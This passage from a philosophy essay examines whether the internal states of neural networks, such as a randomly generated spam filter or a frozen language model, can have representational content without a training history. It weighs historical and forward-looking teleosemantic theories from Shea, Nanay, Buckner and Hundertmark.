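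The outcome of this dispute matters less than it may seem. Papineau grants that one can productively analyse representation without mentioning history. An engineer could learn exactly how the random filter sorts mail by studying the trained one instead.

### When feedback starts

Shea accepts a milder version of the result, in which a swamp creature's states have no content at first but soon acquire some. He imagines two swamp macaques. One reaches accurately for grapes, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. When the macaques first appear, neither is getting anything wrong. Once accurate reaching has fed the first macaque and reinforced its habit, its later attempts have a standard they can fail to meet.

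Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, also argues that Swampman's states come to have content. He keeps a historical requirement that content depend on structures that persist for a reason that gives them a function.

Shea also applies the idea to a simple robot. The value in an internal register determines where the robot stops, and this value changes at random until the robot happens to stop at a power source. Recharging then fixes the value. From then on, reaching the power source is a function of the robot, even though the value arose by chance.

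By Shea's reasoning, the random filter's output could begin to acquire a function in the same way, even during a training session in which no weight changes. Suppose engineers run the training program on the filter, using the original message. The output is already 1, so the slopes are zero and the weights stay the same. They stay the same *because* the output is right, and the program would have changed them if it had been wrong.

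Something similar happens when a manager reviews a new employee's work and confirms her in the job. She works just as she did before, but she now has the job because she does it well. If the filter goes straight into use with its weights frozen, there is no such review. The company may decide to keep it because it works, but then the standard comes from the company's purposes.

### Functions without a past

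Some critics object to historical theories of content for reasons besides Swampman. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, lists the complaint that these theories make content unknowable, because nobody knows the relevant past. For example, someone who downloads a model without any record of its training could examine every weight and still not know what its states are supposed to represent.

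On Nanay's alternative account, an item has the function of doing F if doing F *would* contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness, which includes its relatives' reproduction as well as its own. A failing heart has the function of pumping because pumping would help. Nanay applies this to states that directly guide action. When someone reaches for a cup, a state represents the cup's weight if carrying information about the weight would contribute to the person's fitness.

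This gives Swampman's states content immediately. A network has no fitness, but if we substituted success at blocking spam, the trained and random filters would have the same contents. Shea objects that whether an effect would help depends heavily on the circumstances. M's information would help most people avoid swindlers, but at a charity that gives grants, it would help the filter block messages the staff need to read. Without a past to determine which setting counts, M could have too many functions.

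Mark Bauer's alternative relies on the way scientists explain mechanisms, by working out what each part contributes. As Hundertmark describes it, a state represents a condition only if one part of the system is disposed to produce the state when the condition holds, and another is disposed to respond adaptively to the state. Identical networks in the same surroundings have the same dispositions, so their history makes no difference under this theory.

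The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* argues that Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can understand them well as optimised to match the world, even though no optimisation process produced them. It compares this to explaining a chess grandmaster's moves by the desire to win. The random filter fits its data as well as the trained one does, so we can understand both as optimised to fit the data, even though optimisation did not produce the random filter's weights.

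### What would the system learn from its errors?

*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) bases the content of a system's states on how the system would revise them. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities don't show that she was wrong. But children reliably learn the difference once they find out they've made this mistake, so Buckner concludes that her state already meant *cat*.

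He defines a state's forward-looking content in a given environment as the property that the state would probably come to indicate better if properly functioning error-correcting learning revised it. The learner has to detect its own errors by comparing what it predicts with what it then senses. For instance, an animal that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck may expect quacking and hear none.

Buckner sets aside supervised learning because the teacher, by supplying the right answers, does the work that the theory is meant to explain. That excludes the spam filter, which learns from labels. A language model in pre-training is a better candidate, since it predicts the next word and the text itself shows whether it was right. Two such models with the same weights, learning method and environment would tend to make the same revisions, so their forward-looking contents would be the same, even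 if one of them had random origins.

The theory is harder to apply to a model whose weights are frozen. Buckner says that if frogs can't stop snapping at pellets, no matter how often they find no fly, their fly detector has no forward-looking content. A frozen model resembles these frogs because it can make the same mistake repeatedly without any change to its weights. On this reading, its states had forward-looking content during training and lost it when training ended, even though the weights stayed the same.

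The clause "if it is revised at all" suggests a more generous reading, in which the states keep their content if further training would revise them in a definite direction. But then the ability to learn belongs to the model together with a training program that somebody else would have to run. The direction also depends on the training data. Popular magazines might push a state towards the common belief that blood in the veins is blue, and medical textbooks towards the truth.

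The choice between the readings affects what counts as an error. Suppose the bird app had learned by predicting the next moments of videos, and one of its states leads it to predict a raven's wedge-shaped tail. Its users then take it to the island with crows but no ravens. Judged by the app's training, the state means *raven* and is false of every crow. If the app could still learn, the crows' fan-shaped tails would gradually change its predictions. The state's forward-looking content on the island might then be *crow*, so the state would already be accurate even though it led to a wrong prediction about the tail. If the weights are frozen and only actual learning counts, the state has no forward-looking content and is neither true nor false.

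### A dilemma about normal conditions

Hundertmark argues that an ahistorical theory faces a dilemma if it requires a state, or whatever produces or uses that state, to have certain dispositions that manifest only in suitable surroundings. The theory must then specify which surroundings count as suitable.

If a state's content depends on the system's actual circumstances, content disappears too easily. Timothy Schroeder's theory, for example, requires the system that produces a state to be disposed to change it when it fails to match the world. A blindfold stops the visual system from making such changes, but someone wearing one can still have visual hallucinations. Similarly, an animal in a sheltered breeding programme still acts, but on Nanay's theory it might lose the states that guide its actions, because nothing it did would improve its fitness.

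The alternative is to ask what would happen under standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because the standard conditions for dissolving don't include the film. Likewise, a blindfolded person's visual system could keep its disposition to correct errors, but its standard conditions would have to include light, healthy eyes and the right connections to the brain. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible account of such conditions refers to how the system was designed or selected to work, which makes its history relevant again. He doesn't rule out a non-historical account but says that the theory's defenders need to provide one.

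Buckner's theory seems open to the same dilemma, since its definition refers to learning that functions properly in an environment. Freezing a model's weights prevents it from learning, a little like wrapping the sugar cube prevents it from dissolving. If actual conditions count, the frozen model loses its forward-looking content. If standard conditions count, someone has to explain why they include a training program when the model has none throughout its deployment.

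### Purposes that people have now

Hundertmark targets theories of mental content, but his two conditions can also be used to test deployment functions, which depend on what people use a system for. Both conditions seem to hold. M has a deployment function only if it can help block spam, and whether it does depends on later layers, the mail server and the messages people send. If actual conditions count, M stops representing requests for money whenever the server is down.

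Appealing to standard conditions is less damaging here than in a theory of minds. The users can decide that the filter is for English mail on a working server without consulting its past. If they adopt the random filter in the morning, it can be wrong about the sister's message by the afternoon. Its content will be derived, which a theory based on people's purposes already accepts. On Millikan's theory, history would still matter indirectly, through the users' intentions.

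The users' purposes do much less to determine what conditions inside the network should be, such as how strongly M should affect the next layer. If M should affect it as strongly as training left it, the standard depends on history again. The company could avoid this by keeping a master file of the weights and requiring every running copy to match it. A damaged copy would then be faulty even if a random number generator had produced the master. But the file provides no standard for judging the master itself. If M never helped block spam even in the master, neither the file nor the users' purpose gives M a job at which it could have failed.
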